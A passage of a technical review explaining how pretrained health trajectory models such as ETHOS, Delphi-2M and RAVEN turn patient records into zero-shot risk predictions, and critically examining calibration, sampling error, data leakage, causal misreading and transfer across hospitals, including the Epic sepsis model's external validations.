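# Zero-shot clinical prediction from pretrained health trajectory models, and whether it generalises across hospitals

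## Patient records as sequences, and the two meanings of zero-shot

A health trajectory model is a neural network that takes a patient's coded history and estimates what comes next. Researchers train it on the records of thousands or millions of people to predict each entry from the ones before it. The trained model can then estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital, returning within a month or developing a particular disease, although nobody trained it on a dataset built for any of those questions. The literature calls this zero-shot prediction. Much of its appeal is to hospitals that had no part in building the model. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that most of them lack the computing resources to train one, so a shared model that worked across health systems would be very useful to them. Good results at the hospital that supplied the training data do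 not establish that a model will work at other hospitals.

### From chart to sequence

An electronic health record (EHR) is the timestamped store of diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and admissions that a health system keeps for each patient. MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is a reasonably representative example. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes tables for admissions and ward transfers, laboratory values, microbiology cultures, orders, prescriptions, doses given and bills. The hospital's intensive care units (ICUs) use a second, bedside system that also records infusions, fluid outputs and charted observations.

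Hospitals collect this data to treat patients and to get paid, and both purposes affect what the records contain. Trained coders assign up to 39 diagnosis codes per stay for billing after reading the signed notes, so the code for a disease can enter the record after the patient has gone home. A model given the current stay's codes could therefore see information about the outcome it is meant to predict. For that reason, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) left diagnosis codes out of their model of hospital stays in *Foundation models for electronic health records*. Missing data can also be informative, as Zheng (2026) observes in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, because a clinician may have skipped a laboratory test after judging that the patient didn't need it.

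*Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes ETHOS, a model whose input is a patient's record converted into tokens. A token is one unit from a fixed vocabulary, much like a word fragment in a language model. The researchers sort the patient's events by time and replace each event with one to seven tokens. A diagnosis code becomes three tokens, running from the broad class of disease to the specific variant. A measurement becomes a token for the kind of test, followed by a quantile token that shows which tenth of the training data's values the result falls into. The researchers then add tokens for the time elapsed between events. There are thirteen kinds, the shortest standing for five to fifteen minutes and the longest for about six months. A gap of 1.4 years becomes three six-month tokens, and they discard the exact timestamps. Part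 of a finished sequence might contain tokens for admission, potassium, top tenth, and fifteen minutes to an hour, followed by the tokens for a drug.

Other designs keep far less of the patient record. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a model that uses the first occurrence of each diagnosis and the patient's age at the time, plus death, sex and a few indicators of weight, smoking and drinking. It uses no laboratory values or drugs. This design suits predictions about a patient's coming decades better than predictions about their next few hours on a ward.

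### What next-event training produces

ETHOS and Delphi-2M are both transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT and other language models. A transformer computes each prediction from the earlier tokens within a window of limited length (2,048 tokens for ETHOS), and a mechanism known as attention sets how much each earlier token counts. Training on a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ adjusts the network so as to raise the probability it assigns to real records, one next token at a time:

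$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This stage is pretraining. Nobody has to annotate anything for it, because the record supplies the right answer at every step.

Some of the regularities these models learn are clinically sensible. Renc and colleagues found that ETHOS's internal representations of its ten quantile tokens had lined up from lowest to highest, although the model was never given their order. Delphi-2M's representations grouped diseases largely by their chapter in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, though the chapters were never an input. But Delphi-2M also learned which kind of source had supplied a diagnosis, an artefact of how its training data were assembled. The network models the record, including the habits of the people who keep it, and those habits differ between hospitals.

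The older approach trains one classifier per outcome. Wornow and colleagues built such a baseline for each of 15 prediction tasks. They labelled each example yes or no according to whether the event occurred within a set time window after the moment of prediction. They then counted how often each code had occurred before that moment and trained a gradient boosting machine, an ensemble of decision trees, on the counts. Predicting a new outcome requires new labels and a new model, and positive labels can be scarce. For a new diagnosis of coeliac disease, 62 of the 2,623 training labels were positive.

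With pretraining, most of the work happens before the model is applied to a specific task. Zheng describes this as a change from training one model per task to adapting one model to many tasks. Burkhart and colleagues distinguish three ways to use the pretrained model: take a prediction from it directly, without labels; feed its internal representation of a patient to an ordinary classifier trained on labels; or fine-tune the network itself on a labelled outcome.

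Another approach is to prompt a general language model. The user writes the record out as text and asks a question about it. The model can also encode the record for later prediction, and *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) explores this use. A general model has learned mostly from written language, whereas a trajectory model has learned from the event sequences themselves. Renc and colleagues argued that general models are at a disadvantage because they do not explicitly represent quantities and time. That argument was about GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so it is a poor guide to what general models can do at the end of 2026, though the difference in training material remains.

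### Zero-shot by task and zero-shot by site

In most of these papers, "zero-shot" means zero-shot by task, where the model predicts an outcome without having trained on labelled examples of it. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because a model that predicts mortality this way has trained on sequences containing thousands of death tokens. It has not trained on a dataset built specifically to predict whether a given patient will die during a given stay.

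Zero-shot by site means that the target hospital, where the model is used, contributed no data to any stage of training. A study can have either zero-shot property without the other.

| | Target hospital's data used in training | No data from the target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels for the task** | Wornow and colleagues: one classifier per task, trained and tested on Stanford patients | Burkhart and colleagues: classifiers trained on labelled Boston stays, then applied in Chicago |
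| **No labels for the task** | Renc and colleagues: ETHOS, trained on 90% of the Boston patients and tested on the other 10% | Shmatko and colleagues: Delphi-2M, trained on British volunteers and applied to Danish registries without retraining |

Only strict zero-shot transfer, the lower right cell, fully tests whether zero-shot prediction generalises across hospitals. The ETHOS test used new patients from the hospital where the model was trained, so the same laboratories had run their tests and the same billing office had coded their diagnoses. The Chicago test used a new hospital, but its classifiers were linear probes, simple models fitted on top of the frozen network using labelled outcomes from Boston. Even the Danish example needs qualifying, because its data came from a national registry rather than a hospital, and the researchers first converted the Danish codes to the British format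 and removed any that the British data lacked.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Suppose ten patients enter a hospital and two die. A model had estimated the risk of death at 90% and 80% for those two, and at 85%, 70%, 60%, 60%, 50%, 50%, 40% and 40% for the eight who survived.

The main figure usually reported is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with the outcome ranks above a random patient without it. The 2 patients who died and the 8 who survived form 16 such pairs. The model orders 15 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 15/16, or 0.94. It gets one pair wrong because it scores a survivor at 85% and a patient who died at 80%. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

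So the ranking is excellent, and the probabilities are badly wrong. They average 62.5%, which implies about six deaths, and there were two. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and AUROC is blind to it: dividing all ten risks by 3.125 would bring the average down to the correct 20% and leave the AUROC exactly where it was. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the $N$ predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$ in each, weighted by the number of patients $n_b$:

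$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b-\bar y_b\rvert$$

With the three highest predictions in one bin and the other seven in a second, the ECE in the example is 0.425, an average error of 42.5 percentage points. A doctor deciding whether to treat everyone above a 20% risk would treat all ten patients. Researchers check calibration far less often than ranking, according to the systematic reviews cited in *Calibration*, a paper on the reliability of risk estimates.

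AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The example scores about 0.83. If we add nine copies of each survivor, with the same predicted risk, 2 patients in 82 die. The AUROC stays at 0.94 but the AUPRC falls to 0.58, though the model has not changed. A model with no predictive ability has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of the outcome (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions*). A lower AUPRC at a second hospital may therefore mean only that a smaller share of its patients die.

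### The datasets that recur

MIMIC-IV is the usual training dataset. It covers adults treated in the emergency department or an ICU at a single Boston centre. Its third version includes 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 ICU stays between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Not all papers use the same version, however. ETHOS was trained on version 2.2, which stops in 2019 and has about 65,000 fewer people. The database also omits deaths more than a year after a patient's last discharge, which limits its use for long-range questions.

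EHRSHOT has far fewer patients than MIMIC-IV but a much longer history for each, with 95 times as many recorded encounters for the average patient. Wornow and colleagues released the full coded timelines of 6,739 Stanford patients, including people who had never been in an ICU or emergency department. The timelines contain 41.6 million events across 921,499 visits. They also published CLMBR-T-base, a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients, so its results on EHRSHOT measure performance at the institution where it was pretrained.

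The eICU database is useful because it covers many hospitals across the United States. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues drew it from a telehealth programme that Philips runs for intensive care units, as described in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (2018). *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* reports that it has 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 hospitals, all from 2014 and 2015. It covers only critical care, so it can't be used to follow patients over the years before and after their stays.

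UK Biobank is a research cohort of about 500,000 volunteers, recruited between 2006 and 2010 in middle and early old age. They are on average whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and since everyone had to be alive to enrol, the data contain no deaths before recruitment. The Danish registries avoid this selection by following the whole population, with hospital admissions recorded since 1977 and causes of death since 1970. Shmatko and colleagues used the registry records of 1.93 million people, which lack the data on weight, smoking and alcohol that UK Biobank collects.

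### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals had reason to distrust prediction models developed elsewhere before trajectory models existed. In 2018 Epic Systems, a vendor of record software, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It was a regression with the same coefficients at every site, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, and it was poorly calibrated.

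The change of hospital explains only part of that gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after clinicians had acted. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that accuracy fell to chance in a later analysis that kept only data from before any test or treatment. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability had come from doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. Still, results varied widely between sites, with scores ranging from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 in the external validations listed in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

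The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients instead of using fixed coefficients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. However, the score at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a single alert threshold could not have worked for both. All four systems had tuned the model before switching it on, and we don't yet know how well it performs at a new hospital without tuning. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

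## How a trajectory model turns a record into a probability

A regression such as Epic's produces one number for one outcome, whereas a trajectory model produces a probability for every token that could come next in the record. Turning those probabilities into a patient's risk of dying in hospital takes a further step. Research groups do this in different ways, and their choice affects both what the final number means and how much computing it needs.

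### One patient as tokens

An invented patient, a woman with diabetes, arrives in an emergency department with a fever. The table shows part of her record and roughly how the ETHOS scheme would encode it.

| In the hospital's database | As tokens |
|---|---|
| Woman, aged 66 when the record begins | female; 65–70 years |
| Earlier stay: type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar (code E11.65) | E11; 65 |
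| Earlier stay: metformin (code A10BA02) | A10; B; A02 |
| Eight months with no entries | 6 months |
| 14:05, arrives in the emergency department | emergency admission |
| 14:50, lactate 3.4 mmol/L | 15 minutes to 1 hour; lactate; Q9 |
| 17:30, admitted to a ward | 2 to 6 hours; inpatient admission |

Renc and colleagues start every sequence with six fixed facts: sex, race, marital status, body mass index, age and the date at which the record starts. This patient's diabetes code begins with E11, as does every other code for type 2 diabetes, and the code for every diabetes drug begins with A10. The model can therefore learn something about a rarely used drug from more common drugs whose codes start the same way.

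The lactate result of 3.4 falls in Q9, the band from the 80th to the 90th percentile of the training data. All tests share the same ten quantile tokens, so Q9 represents a different range of values after lactate than after sodium. The token does not preserve the exact result, so if the lactate band ran from 2.9 to 4.0, results of 3.0 and 3.9 would get the same token. Renc and colleagues chose ten bands because clinically significant changes often amount to shifts of 10 or 20 percent. The cut-points between bands come from the Boston data, which matters when the model is used at another hospital.

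Researchers have some freedom in where they put a token. MIMIC-IV doesn't give an exact time for the first-day SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, so ETHOS places the score right after admission to intensive care, although it summarises the day that follows. When making predictions, the researchers withhold the true score and have the model predict it. Diagnosis codes raise a similar problem. Coders assign them after discharge, but a sample timeline from Renc and colleagues puts them straight after the stay's admission token. A forecast that starts a day into the stay could therefore use them, although one that starts at the admission token can't.

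### The training objective

Training raises the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to real records. The product given earlier for a whole sequence becomes a sum:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the true token after the lactate token is Q9, and the network gives it a probability of 0.1. It then contributes log 0.1, or −2.30, to the sum. Adjusting the network's weights to raise this probability to 0.2 would raise the contribution to −1.61. Training repeats such adjustments a very large number of times over the whole dataset.

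The training objective weights every token equally, so a death token counts no more than a sodium result, and records contain far more sodium results than deaths. Codes for diagnoses such as hypertension also tend to reappear at later visits, so a model can do well on the objective by copying old diagnoses forward. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this repetition in RAVEN, a model trained on records from NYU Langone Health in New York. RAVEN's objective multiplies a code's weight by a factor $\lambda$ for each time the code has already appeared in the patient's history, down to a fixed minimum. At $\lambda=0.5$, a diagnosis recorded three times before counts one-eighth as much as a new one, unless the minimum is higher.

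After training, some predictions require only the next-token probabilities. The SOFA token always has the same place in an ETHOS sequence, and a quantile token always follows it. The expected SOFA score is the sum of each quantile's probability multiplied by the average score in that quantile. Death has no fixed place in the sequence, so the next-token probabilities are not enough to predict it. The next token for the woman in the table will probably be a diagnosis or a ward transfer, and if she dies during this stay, the death token could come hundreds of tokens later.

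### Counting simulated futures

ETHOS bridges that distance by simulation. Starting from the woman's admission token, a program draws the next token at random, using the model's probabilities. It appends the token to her record, feeds the longer record back into the model and draws again, until it reaches either a discharge or a death. The result is one rollout, a single simulated future. The program then returns to the admission token and starts over. If $M$ of $N$ rollouts reach death before discharge, the estimated risk of dying in hospital is

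$$\hat p=\frac{M}{N}$$

Renc and colleagues used 20 rollouts per admission. To predict readmission within 30 days, they started each rollout at the discharge token and stopped it at a new admission, at death, or when the time tokens added up to more than 30 days. They estimated the length of an intensive care stay by adding up the time tokens before discharge, excluding rollouts in which the patient died.

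The group later built a risk-estimation system, ARES, on a revised ETHOS. In *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) raised the number of rollouts to 100. They also changed the vocabulary, which now has 19 time-gap tokens and represents the patient's age with two quantile tokens, so 46 becomes Q5 followed by Q7.

One advantage of rollouts is that the same set can be used to estimate many risks. ARES uses one set to estimate the risks of death, admission to intensive care and an unusually long stay, as well as the risk that at least one of the three happens. Separate classifiers would give a risk for each outcome, but those three numbers aren't enough to calculate the combined risk, because the outcomes depend on one another. Rollouts account for this dependence automatically, since a simulated patient who dies on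 day 8 can't also stay for ten days.

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, used this approach for 78 prediction tasks with Comet, a family of models from Epic. They also checked whether the models generated nonexistent codes, an error specific to simulation that could occur where several tokens make up one code. In 25 simulated one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients, invalid codes were rare, and rarer in the larger models.

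### Reading off a daily rate

Delphi-2M would receive much less about the woman with diabetes: her sex, the code E11 and her age at that diagnosis, and perhaps her weight and habits. For each disease she hasn't yet had, and for death, it computes a rate per day, $\lambda_i=e^{z_i}$, where $z_i$ is the network's raw output.

Shmatko and colleagues treat the possible events as competitors in a race. Each has a random waiting time $T_i$ that follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda_i$, and the one with the shortest wait happens next. The probability that event $j$ wins, and the distribution of the time $T^*$ until somebody wins, are

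$$P(\text{next event is } j)=\frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i \lambda_i},\qquad T^*\sim\text{Exponential}\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\Big)$$

An ordinary language model also uses the first expression to choose its next token. The second adds a term to the training objective, $\log\Lambda-\Lambda T^*$, where $\Lambda$ is the sum of the rates. Delphi-2M therefore learns to predict when the next event will come as well as what it will be. To simulate a future, a program draws a waiting time for every event and keeps the shortest.

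For a single disease over a short horizon $h$, no simulation is necessary:

$$P(T_i\le h)=1-e^{-\lambda_i h}$$

A rate of 0.0001 per day gives a risk of 3.6% over a year. This calculation has no sampling error because it doesn't use sampling.

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant over the horizon. This is reasonable over a few months but wrong over a few decades, because risks rise with age and change with each new diagnosis. Shmatko and colleagues partly address this by adding "no event" tokens throughout each record, on average one every five years. These mark time passing without an event and let the network update its rates. A user can also insert one to obtain the risk at a chosen age.

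Longer horizons bring in competing events as well. Applied naively over ten years, the rate of 0.0001 per day gives a risk of 31%. But suppose the same patient's death rate is 0.0002 per day. Some of the deaths will come before the disease can, and the chance of her actually getting the disease within ten years, with both rates held constant, is

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0003}\left(1-e^{-0.0003\times 3652.5}\right)\approx 22\%$$

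Simulation handles both problems because the program recalculates all the rates after each event. Shmatko and colleagues simulated one future for each of more than 63,000 people from the age of 60, then compared disease rates at ages 70 to 75 with the real ones. One simulation per person is enough for this comparison because chance errors largely cancel across so many people. It isn't enough to forecast one person's risk, since a single simulation can only give 0% or 100%.

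### Asking about one future visit

RAVEN treats everything recorded at one visit as an unordered set. A separator token marks the end of the set and carries the date of the next visit. The network estimates from the separator's position, for each of 42,337 tokens separately, the probability that the token will appear at the next visit.

This suggests a shortcut. To ask about the woman's risk of dementia in five years, Gao and colleagues end her record with a separator dated five years ahead and run the network once. They define dementia by a set of codes $S$, add up the raw outputs $z_k$ for the codes in the set, and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

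$$\text{score}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k\in S}z_k\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At NYU this score ranked patients better than rollouts from comparison models that the group trained on the same data. Increasing the number of rollouts from 4 to 256 did not close the gap, and the comparison models stopped improving at around 64. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because those models were also trained with different objectives. One of them stopped each rollout after 512 tokens even if it had not reached the horizon, which could miss late events in patients whose records have the most entries.

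Adding the raw outputs for a set of codes multiplies their odds, so the score is not the probability of developing the disease. If two codes each have a 10% chance of appearing, each has odds of 1 to 9, and the formula gives odds of 1 to 81, or a score of 1.2%. But the chance that at least one of them appears must be at least 10%. The score therefore depends on how many codes the researchers put in the set.

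The query also concerns one visit on one date, and assumes the visit happens. A five-year risk should cover the whole five years, so it can't be lower than the same person's four-year risk. When Gao and colleagues tested horizons of one, two, three, four and five years, the scores rose or held steady throughout in only 20% to 47% of patient histories, depending on the disease. They recommend using the raw score to rank patients, not as an absolute risk. They could turn it into a usable probability by fitting a correction to patients with known outcomes, but that requires labels, which the zero-shot approach was largely meant to avoid.

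### How many futures are enough

Suppose that 7 of 100 rollouts for the woman with diabetes end in death. Her estimated risk is 7%, but another 100 rollouts might easily give 4% or 10%. The standard error of a proportion is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.07\times 0.93}{100}}\approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 14%. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

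Rare outcomes are harder to estimate from a small number of rollouts. If the model's true probability for an event is 0.5%, the chance of seeing no cases in 20 rollouts is $0.995^{20}$, or about 90%. The chance is still 73% with 64 rollouts and 61% with 100. If a case does appear among 20 rollouts, the estimate is at least 5%, which is at least ten times the true value. The original ETHOS tests were exposed to this problem because only 2.0% of the test admissions ended in death. A patient at exactly that risk has a 67% chance of showing no deaths in 20 rollouts. Renc and colleagues considered the 21 possible scores enough to draw a curve of the model's performance, and they fitted a smooth function to it.

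Ranking patients by risk also becomes less accurate, as the individual estimates do, because so many patients tie at an estimated risk of zero. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an outcome that affects 1 patient in 10,000. With 100 rollouts per patient, a patient at ten times the average risk gets a higher score than a patient at average risk only 9.4% of the time.

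Sampling error can also make a model look more responsive to new information than it is. ARES recalculates a patient's risk after each new token, and Renc and colleagues show the resulting curve for someone who later died. When a lactate test entered the record, the combined risk of death, intensive care or a long stay rose from 41% to 56%. It fell back when the next token showed that the result was in Q9. They present this as the model responding to the test and then to its result. That may be right, since ordering a lactate test suggests that a doctor is worried. But if each estimate rests on 100 separate rollouts, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the jump is only about twice its standard error. They also picked it out of a curve covering nearly 1,000 tokens, which should contain a number of such jumps by chance alone. The same curve shows the risk of intensive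 care rising to nearly 100% with the code for intubation. Sampling error can't explain that rise, though they note that it comes too late to help anyone.

ARES also sorts risks into five levels, the lowest of which covers 0% to 20%. Levels this wide hide most of the noise, but they also hide large differences in risk. The average risk of dying in hospital in the ARES data was 1.85%, so a patient at ten times the average would still be in the lowest level.

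More rollouts bring the estimate closer to the model's probability, which may differ from the patient's true risk. If a model trained in Boston gives a patient a 7% risk of death at a hospital where 3% of such patients die, ten thousand rollouts will still produce an estimate close to 7%. The error bands around the ARES curves cover only the error from sampling a limited number of rollouts.

### Computing cost and less wasteful estimates

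In 2024, generating 1,000 tokens with ETHOS took about 15 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Renc and colleagues expected that running many rollouts in parallel would cut response times to between 1 and 30 seconds.

Evaluating the method on a whole test set takes much more computation. Solo and colleagues rebuilt the ARES pipeline and needed 4.3 million rollouts to predict hospital deaths, 100 for each of about 43,000 cases. They timed the original code for an hour on eight A100s and estimated that the full run would take 1,537 GPU-hours, or about two minutes per case. The original code recomputed the whole record for every new token. Storing the intermediate results instead cut the total to about 165 hours, or 14 seconds per case.

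Solo and colleagues also noticed that the original ETHOS code leaves dropout on during simulation. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, and programmers normally turn it off afterwards. Neither ETHOS paper mentions this. They kept it on so that their comparison with the original would be fair.

The larger contribution from Solo and colleagues was two estimators that get more information from each rollout. At every step, the model calculates the probability that the next token is death. The estimators keep these probabilities, whereas ordinary counting uses them only to make the random draws and then records whether the patient died.

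SCOPE adds up the probabilities along an ordinary rollout, stopping when the outcome occurs or the time window ends. If the probability of death at step $t$ is $p_t$, one rollout gives

$$S=\sum_t p_t$$

The average of $S$ over many rollouts is correct. At each step, adding $p_t$ instead of counting deaths undercounts by $1-p_t$ if death occurs, which has probability $p_t$, and overcounts by $p_t$ if it doesn't, which has probability $1-p_t$. These errors cancel on average. But the sum for a single rollout can exceed 1. For example, if the outcome is a head within three tosses of a fair coin, each toss adds 0.5, so the sequence tail, tail, head gives 1.5. Capping such sums at 1 would make the average too low.

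REACH avoids this by forbidding the outcome. The program sets the probability of the death token to zero, scales up the others, and simulates a future in which the patient always survives, while keeping a note of what each $p_t$ would have been. It then calculates the chance that death would have struck at least once along the way:

$$R=1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$$

Suppose a short rollout for the woman with diabetes has three steps, with death probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, and she survives them all. Ordinary counting scores it as 0, SCOPE gives 7%, and REACH gives $1-0.99\times0.98\times0.96$, or 6.9%. Solo and colleagues proved that REACH is correct on average and never noisier than either of the other methods for the same number of rollouts. SCOPE has no such guarantee, but it can use one set of rollouts for any number of outcomes. For each outcome, REACH has to simulate a replacement for every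 rollout in which that outcome occurred.

They tested both on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV and 10 at the University of Chicago, measuring how many tokens each method had to generate to come within 0.01 of the AUROC from 100 ordinary rollouts. The median reduction was between 2.5-fold and 3.4-fold. For dangerously high sodium in MIMIC-IV, SCOPE needed about 600 tokens per patient, compared with 51,000 for ordinary counting. For admission to intensive care in the same data, there was no reduction. Solo and colleagues suggest that earlier tokens usually signal such an admission, so its probability is already close to 1 by the time it happens, which leaves little to average out.

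In ranking patients by their risk of dying in hospital on the rebuilt ARES model, SCOPE with 11 rollouts and REACH with 10 did as well as 100 rollouts counted in the ordinary way. With a single rollout, either method did better than ordinary counting did with 40. Needing fewer rollouts makes it more practical to update risks frequently on a ward, but it doesn't make the model more accurate, because the benchmark throughout was the same model's estimate from more rollouts.

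### Outcomes without a token

A trajectory model can only forecast what its vocabulary can express. Delphi-2M keeps only the first occurrence of each diagnosis code, so it can't forecast a later episode that doctors would record under the same code. ETHOS has tokens for the 200 most common laboratory tests but none for the contents of doctors' notes. Even when a test has tokens, their ranges may not match the threshold of interest. Someone who wants the risk of a potassium level above 6.0 can use ETHOS to estimate the risk of a result in the top tenth, but the top tenth may start well below 6.0.

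Researchers can sometimes work around this by adding tokens before training. SCOPE and REACH only work when the outcome is a single token, so if an outcome depends on a combination of entries, researchers must insert a special token wherever that combination occurs. But they must then know before training which outcome they want to predict, which loses some of the flexibility that makes zero-shot prediction attractive.

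When an outcome is defined by several codes, the definition needs checking. Gao and colleagues count a patient as having dementia if the record contains any diagnosis or drug on a list that includes mild cognitive impairment, which many doctors would not call dementia. They also point out that the first code can appear well after the disease begins. A trajectory model forecasts entries in the record. An undiagnosed disease produces no token, and a patient readmitted to a different hospital looks the same in a single hospital's data as one who was not readmitted.

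### A forecast is not the effect of a treatment

A rollout can start from any sequence of tokens, so one could try to compare two treatments by adding the token for drug A to a patient's record and simulating, then doing the same for drug B. Renc and colleagues proposed this in 2024, suggesting that ETHOS could determine which drug "might yield better clinical and cost outcomes" for a particular patient.

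A trajectory model's simulations can't show which treatment is better for a patient without further assumptions. Simulating drug A estimates what happened to similar patients whose doctors chose drug A, and doctors choose for reasons that the record may not contain. The model therefore estimates $P(\text{death}\mid \text{history}, A)$, but the choice between treatments depends on $P(\text{death}\mid \text{history}, \text{do}(A))$, the risk if someone gave the drug regardless of those reasons.

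The risk a model predicts for patients who receive a treatment can differ greatly from the treatment's effect. Suppose 100 patients have identical tokens, but to a doctor at the bedside, 50 look gravely ill and the other 50 look better. The risk of death is 20% in the first group and 4% in the second. Drug A has no effect, but doctors give it to 40 of the sicker patients and only 10 of the others. The expected death rate is then 16.8% among patients who got the drug and 7.2% among those who didn't. A perfect trajectory model with unlimited rollouts would reproduce both figures, and reading them as treatment effects would lead to the false conclusion that the drug more than doubles the risk of death.

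In a real example from the ARES curve, the code for manual chest compressions raised the patient's estimated risk of death to about 25%. This is a sensible forecast, because people who need chest compressions often die, but it is not a reason to withhold them.

Confusingly, Renc and colleagues call ETHOS's predictions "causal", by which they mean that the model uses only information from before the moment of prediction. Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating the patterns in Delphi-2M as causes that doctors could act on. Gao and colleagues say that estimating treatment effects would take explicit causal assumptions and studies designed for the purpose, neither of which RAVEN has.

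Every forecast reflects the treatment that past patients received, even when the question isn't about treatment. If ETHOS gives the woman with diabetes a 2% risk of dying, that figure describes how patients like her fared under the care they received in Boston. Some of them may have survived only because someone recognised the danger and acted quickly. If a hospital withheld that care because her predicted risk was low, her actual risk could be higher than 2%.

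## Tests at the hospital that supplied the training data

Most published zero-shot results come from testing a model on new patients at the hospital that supplied its training data. A trajectory model that failed this test would be unlikely to work at other hospitals. ETHOS scored high, though some of its scores are less reliable than they appear.

### ETHOS in Boston

In 2024 Renc and colleagues tested ETHOS on 26,758 MIMIC-IV patients whose records they had kept out of training. A single trained network produced every result in the table.

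| Forecast | Starting point | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | hospital admission | AUROC 0.921 (0.908–0.931) |
| Death in intensive care | ICU admission | AUROC 0.927 (0.914–0.938) |
| Death in intensive care, sepsis patients only | ICU admission | AUROC 0.889 (0.870–0.906) |
| Return to intensive care | ICU discharge | AUROC 0.807 (0.786–0.827) |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | hospital discharge | AUROC 0.749 (0.743–0.755) |
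| Length of ICU stay | ICU admission | average error 2.26 days (2.16–2.36) |
| First-day SOFA score | ICU admission | average error 1.50 points (1.48–1.53) |
| Billing group, out of 771 | hospital discharge | 84.8% correct (84.4–85.2%) |

The mortality figures come from large samples of 43,309 hospital admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death, and 7,483 ICU admissions, 7.0% of which did. Samples for narrower questions are much smaller. For return to intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, the test set had only 174 cases, and the AUROC of 0.667 had an interval of 0.402 to 0.839, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

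Renc and colleagues compared most of these results with figures from other papers. For death in intensive care, the published AUROCs they found ranged from 0.642 to 0.918. Such a wide range from studies of largely the same database suggests that the choice of patients and the moment of prediction matter at least as much as the algorithm. Many of the earlier studies excluded some kinds of patient, and some used MIMIC-III, an older release. Renc and colleagues acknowledge that this makes direct comparison difficult. Because the patients differed, their model's score of 0.927 is not evidence that its method is better than the one that scored 0.918.

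For hospital readmission, a specialised network built by another group had reached 0.791 on about 14,500 admissions, better than ETHOS's 0.749. Renc and colleagues tried to run the network on their own data, roughly 400,000 admissions, but it needs a similarity score for every pair of admissions and exhausted two terabytes of memory. Instead, they used that group's method of extracting features and trained four conventional models on the features. The best, a gradient boosting machine, reached 0.675.

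This is the fairest comparison in the paper, because all the models used the same split of the same patients. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the models had different inputs. The conventional models used data from the hospital stay that was ending, whereas ETHOS could use up to 2,048 tokens of a patient's history, which for many patients would include earlier stays. People who have returned to hospital before tend to return again, so some of the gap in performance probably comes from the longer history.

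### Codes written after the outcome

For patients still in intensive care after 24 hours, ETHOS predicted death with an AUROC of 0.928, almost exactly the same as at admission. A day of monitoring should make these deaths easier to predict. The patients who remain may be harder to tell apart. A more worrying possibility is that the input at admission already included information about whether the patient died.

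Coders assign diagnosis codes after discharge, but the sample ETHOS timeline places these codes after the hospital admission token, and ICU admission normally comes later. If the sample is typical, the input to a forecast made at ICU admission includes the stay's final diagnoses.

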